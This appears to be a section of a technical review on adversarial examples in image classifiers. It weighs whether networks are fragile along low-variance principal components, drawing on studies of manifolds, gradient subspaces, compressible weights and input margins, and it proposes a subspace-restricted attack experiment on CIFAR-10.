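*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* gives an extreme case in which one feature is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and every other feature is noise with a standard deviation of about 10. The informative feature has the lowest variance, and a classifier that uses it alone is always right. A change of length 1 reaches this classifier's boundary, but no accurate classifier could require a larger change, so this sensitivity is not excessive.

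Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset in which a more robust alternative does exist. Each point has 100 coordinates. The first is ε for one class and −ε for the other. The second takes twelve values at intervals of 10, alternating between the two classes. The rest are noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can separate the classes by the second coordinate, with boundaries up to 5 away from every point, but it has to learn the alternating pattern. It can instead use the first coordinate, which requires only a single straight boundary, but that boundary is only ε away from the points.

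With ε below 0.2, a fully connected network with ten hidden layers used the second coordinate and hardly used the first. Once ε passed 0.5, it switched abruptly to using only the first. That coordinate has the lowest variance of all 100 when ε is below 1. Its variance is ε², compared with 1 for each noise coordinate and about 1,190 for the second coordinate. Just past the switch, the network's boundary was about ten times closer to the data than the boundary it had used before, which was 5 away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training favours boundaries that keep each class in one connected region.

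The dataset is artificial, but it shows how a network can come to depend on a low-variance component without its decision boundary tilting in a way that is useless for accuracy. The first coordinate predicts the label perfectly, and the network is fragile because it learns this simple rule instead of a robust one.

Ilyas and others take a similar position in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that attacks exploit "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. As *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* recounts, they trained a network only on adversarial images, each with the wrong label that the attack had produced, and the network still classified ordinary test images well. It could not have learned to do this if the attacks had changed only patterns unrelated to the label.

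The result is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of Tanay and Griffin's account, in which the boundary tilts along directions that contribute nothing to accuracy. But it doesn't establish how much variance the non-robust features have. They could be predictive low-variance components, as in the artificial dataset, or combinations of components from across the variance range. Filtering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points, which suggests that the high frequencies contain some information about the label, most of which a network can also get from lower frequencies.

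### Flat subspaces and curved data

Another explanation is based on the curved manifold on which natural images lie, rather than on variance. Stutz and others, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), approximated the manifold of each class with generative networks and found that most adversarial images leave it. They also found adversarial images that stay on the manifold, which they regard as ordinary generalisation errors. In one of their examples, an MNIST digit leaves the manifold when its blank border is changed. Pixels there vary little, so for that dataset their explanation partly agrees with the low-variance account.

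In general the two differ, because PCA can describe only flat subspaces. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with coordinates a and b, and the label depends on whether a is positive. Both principal components have a variance of 0.5, so there is no low-variance component to remove. Now consider a classifier with the score

a + 100(r − 1)

where r is the distance from the centre. On the circle r is always 1, so this classifier makes no more mistakes than one that uses a alone. But a point with a = 0.5 changes its label if it moves inwards by about 0.005, whereas the classifier that uses a alone requires a move of 0.5. The extra sensitivity is entirely along a direction in which the data do not vary, and that direction is different at every point of the circle. No fixed set of components captures it.

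The manifold of natural images curves in a similar way. As a digit slides across the frame, each pixel in its path goes from blank to ink and back, and the image follows a curved path through many components. The natural images inside the subspace of the top 25 components therefore fill only a thin part of it, and an attack can leave the manifold without leaving the subspace. Carlini and Wagner's attacks through the top components defeat a defence that relies on a flat approximation, but they are not evidence against the view that adversarial images lie off the manifold.

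A short proof is possible only when the data actually lie in a flat subspace. The earlier argument about blank MNIST pixels then extends to every direction perpendicular to that subspace. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights along such a direction stay at their random starting values unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them.

The dimpled manifold model of Shamir and others offers a reason why decision boundaries come so close to natural images. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* summarizes the model as saying that training images of different classes push the boundary in opposite directions, so that it lies close to the image manifold, with small dimples around the images. The shortest path across such a boundary leads off the manifold in a direction that varies from image to image, so deleting the same components from every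 image would give little protection. The failure of projection in convolutional networks is consistent with this model but supports it only weakly, because any explanation that doesn't depend on fixed low-variance directions fits equally well.

### Directions that come from the weights

Like the low-variance account, recent work on the geometry of attacks finds a few important directions. These directions are properties of the classifier rather than the data, so the work does not support the account, although it sometimes sounds as if it does.

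*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) forms a matrix from the gradients of a classifier's score at n images, after scaling each gradient to length 1:

G = (1/n) Σ ηᵢηᵢᵀ

G has the same form as the data covariance matrix C, with gradients in place of images. Its top eigenvectors are the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive across many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others, and later Khrulkov and Oseledets, found that a single change along these directions can fool the classifier on many images. The low-variance account requires the top eigenvectors of G to line up with the last eigenvectors of C, which does not follow from G having a few dominant eigenvectors.

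Liu, Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial changes have low rank. To a first approximation, the smallest successful change points along the difference between the gradients of two classes' scores, so it lies in the subspace spanned by all the classes' gradients. For ImageNet, that subspace has at most 1,000 dimensions out of about 150,000. The argument applies to any classifier with smooth enough scores, whatever its training data, so it isn't evidence for or against the importance of low-variance components.

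Their experiments concern a different kind of rank. They treat the change to an image as a grid of numbers and decompose it into products of one vertical and one horizontal pattern, each weighted by a singular value. With only the top 20% of singular values, C&W attacks had a median distortion of 2.44, just 7% above the original 2.27. But low rank in this sense is not the same as high or low variance. A checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel and a smooth fade from left to right both have rank 1, although photographs vary very little along the checkerboard and a great deal along the fade.

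Liu, Shi and colleagues do show that directions learned from gradients help attackers. They trained an autoencoder on the gradients of one network and used it to narrow the search in attacks on other networks. This reduced the median L2 distortion for an ImageNet vision transformer from 1.63 to 1.07 in an attack that receives only the predicted label.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains how such directions can arise inside a network. In the paper's spectral sense, a weight matrix is compressible if a few of its singular values are much larger than the others, so that a matrix of lower rank can replace it. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 leaves the length of every input unchanged. A matrix of the same size with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero makes inputs along one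 direction ten times longer, even though the squared entries of each matrix add up to 100. An attacker who finds that direction can use it to amplify a small change to the input.

They prove that the largest singular value of an h-by-h matrix W is at most

[(1 − ε) / (1 − β)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, k is the number of dominant singular values, ε is the share of the total that the others hold, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are. The bound rises as k falls, but it can be very loose. For the matrix with a single singular value of 10 it gives 100. The case for a real effect on robustness therefore rests on their experiments, in which compressible networks were easier to attack across several datasets and architectures, even after adversarial training.

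The amplified direction could be a high-variance or a low-variance component. If it is a high-variance one, the layer stretches natural images and attacks alike. If it is a low-variance one, along which natural images have a standard deviation of, say, 0.01, a tenfold amplification raises that to only 0.1, while an attack of length 0.05 along it moves the output by 0.5. Compressible weights could therefore make a low-variance component dangerous, but they could just as well create a sensitive direction among the top 25 components, which a projection defence would not remove.

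### Comparing subspaces on one fixed network

One could test the sensitivity claim directly by taking a single trained network with fixed weights and finding the smallest image change that fools it within each of three subspaces: the top principal components, the bottom ones, and random directions. The subspaces must have equal dimension because more directions always give an attacker more choice.

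Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) came close to this experiment, for another purpose, in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. They wanted to predict which of many trained networks would do best on new images. They suspected that the distance to the nearest boundary was a poor guide because that boundary usually lies in a direction that does not matter for natural images, so they measured the distance within only the top three to eight principal components.

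Restricting changes to the top components raised the average rank correlation between distance and test accuracy from 0.24 to 0.66 over eight sets of networks (1 would be perfect agreement). For one set of CIFAR-10 networks, it rose from 0.03 to 0.80. Allowing more components moved the correlation back towards that of the unrestricted distance. The restriction lowered the correlation, however, for one set of networks trained without a common technique called batch normalisation. In the later thesis, unrestricted changes were invisible, while changes in the top components blacked out parts of CIFAR-10 photographs and gave some pictures of clothing ghostly sleeves. The boundaries that ordinary attacks find apparently have little to do with how well a network handles natural images.

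Mouton and colleagues then moved the restriction down the ranking, ten components at a time, for fully convolutional networks trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same image size and classes as CIFAR-10. The average distance to the decision boundary fell rapidly after the first few groups of components. They conclude that modern networks are vulnerable partly because decision boundaries are nearby along components 100 to 1,000.

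Those components have much less variance than the first few, but they are not the last ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector examines only components from 2,500 onwards in CIFAR-10 images, so it would miss an attack through components 100 to 1,000, apart from the effects of clipping. The middle components also seemed to matter on MNIST, where Bhagoji and colleagues found that removing components 101 to 331 made a large difference to attacks on their SVM. Dividing components into high-variance and low-variance groups may be too coarse.

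Beyond component 1,000 the average distance rose again, but Mouton and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because the attack struggled to reach any boundary with valid pixel values. The attack was restricted to ten components. If a network responded equally along all 3,072, that restriction would multiply the necessary distortion by √(3,072/10), or about 17.5, and changes that large run into the limits on pixel values. But if the boundary were very close along the last components, the attack should seldom have reached those limits. Its difficulty is therefore weak evidence that the last components are not the most sensitive ones.

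Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided this difficulty by ignoring the limits on pixel values, so some of their altered images were not valid. They also repeated their measurements along random directions and found no differences in distance. This is expected because every random subspace contains a little of each component, sensitive or not. Random directions are a useful baseline for the other two subspaces, but they cannot show which components are sensitive.

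A fuller test on CIFAR-10 could restrict the attack to 300 components at a time. Suppose the smallest unrestricted change has a length of 0.20. If the network were equally sensitive along all components, the smallest change in every 300-component subspace would have a length of about 0.64, since √(3,072/300) is 3.2. If the length were instead 0.30 in the bottom 300 and 0.90 in the top 300, the earlier formula for restricted attacks would put about 44% of the squared gradient in the bottom components and 5% in the top ones. That would strongly support the sensitivity claim, and the opposite result would refute it for that network. Running the attack with and without limits on pixel values would show how much they affect the comparison. On MNIST, the components with zero variance would need a separate test.

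Measuring the network's sensitivity to each data component uⱼ directly takes less computation than running an attack. The average share of the squared gradient along uⱼ is uⱼᵀGuⱼ. These shares add up to 1, so each would be 1/3,072 if a CIFAR-10 network were equally sensitive to all components. However, the shares describe the network only at the images themselves, and the gradient can change between an image and the decision boundary.

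To test whether the sensitivity is excessive, which neither measurement would show, one could also train a new classifier on each subspace alone and record its accuracy. If attacks within the bottom components needed very little distortion and a classifier could learn almost nothing from those components, the sensitivity would be out of proportion to their usefulness. If the classifier learned a lot from them, the explanation of Ilyas and others would fit better.
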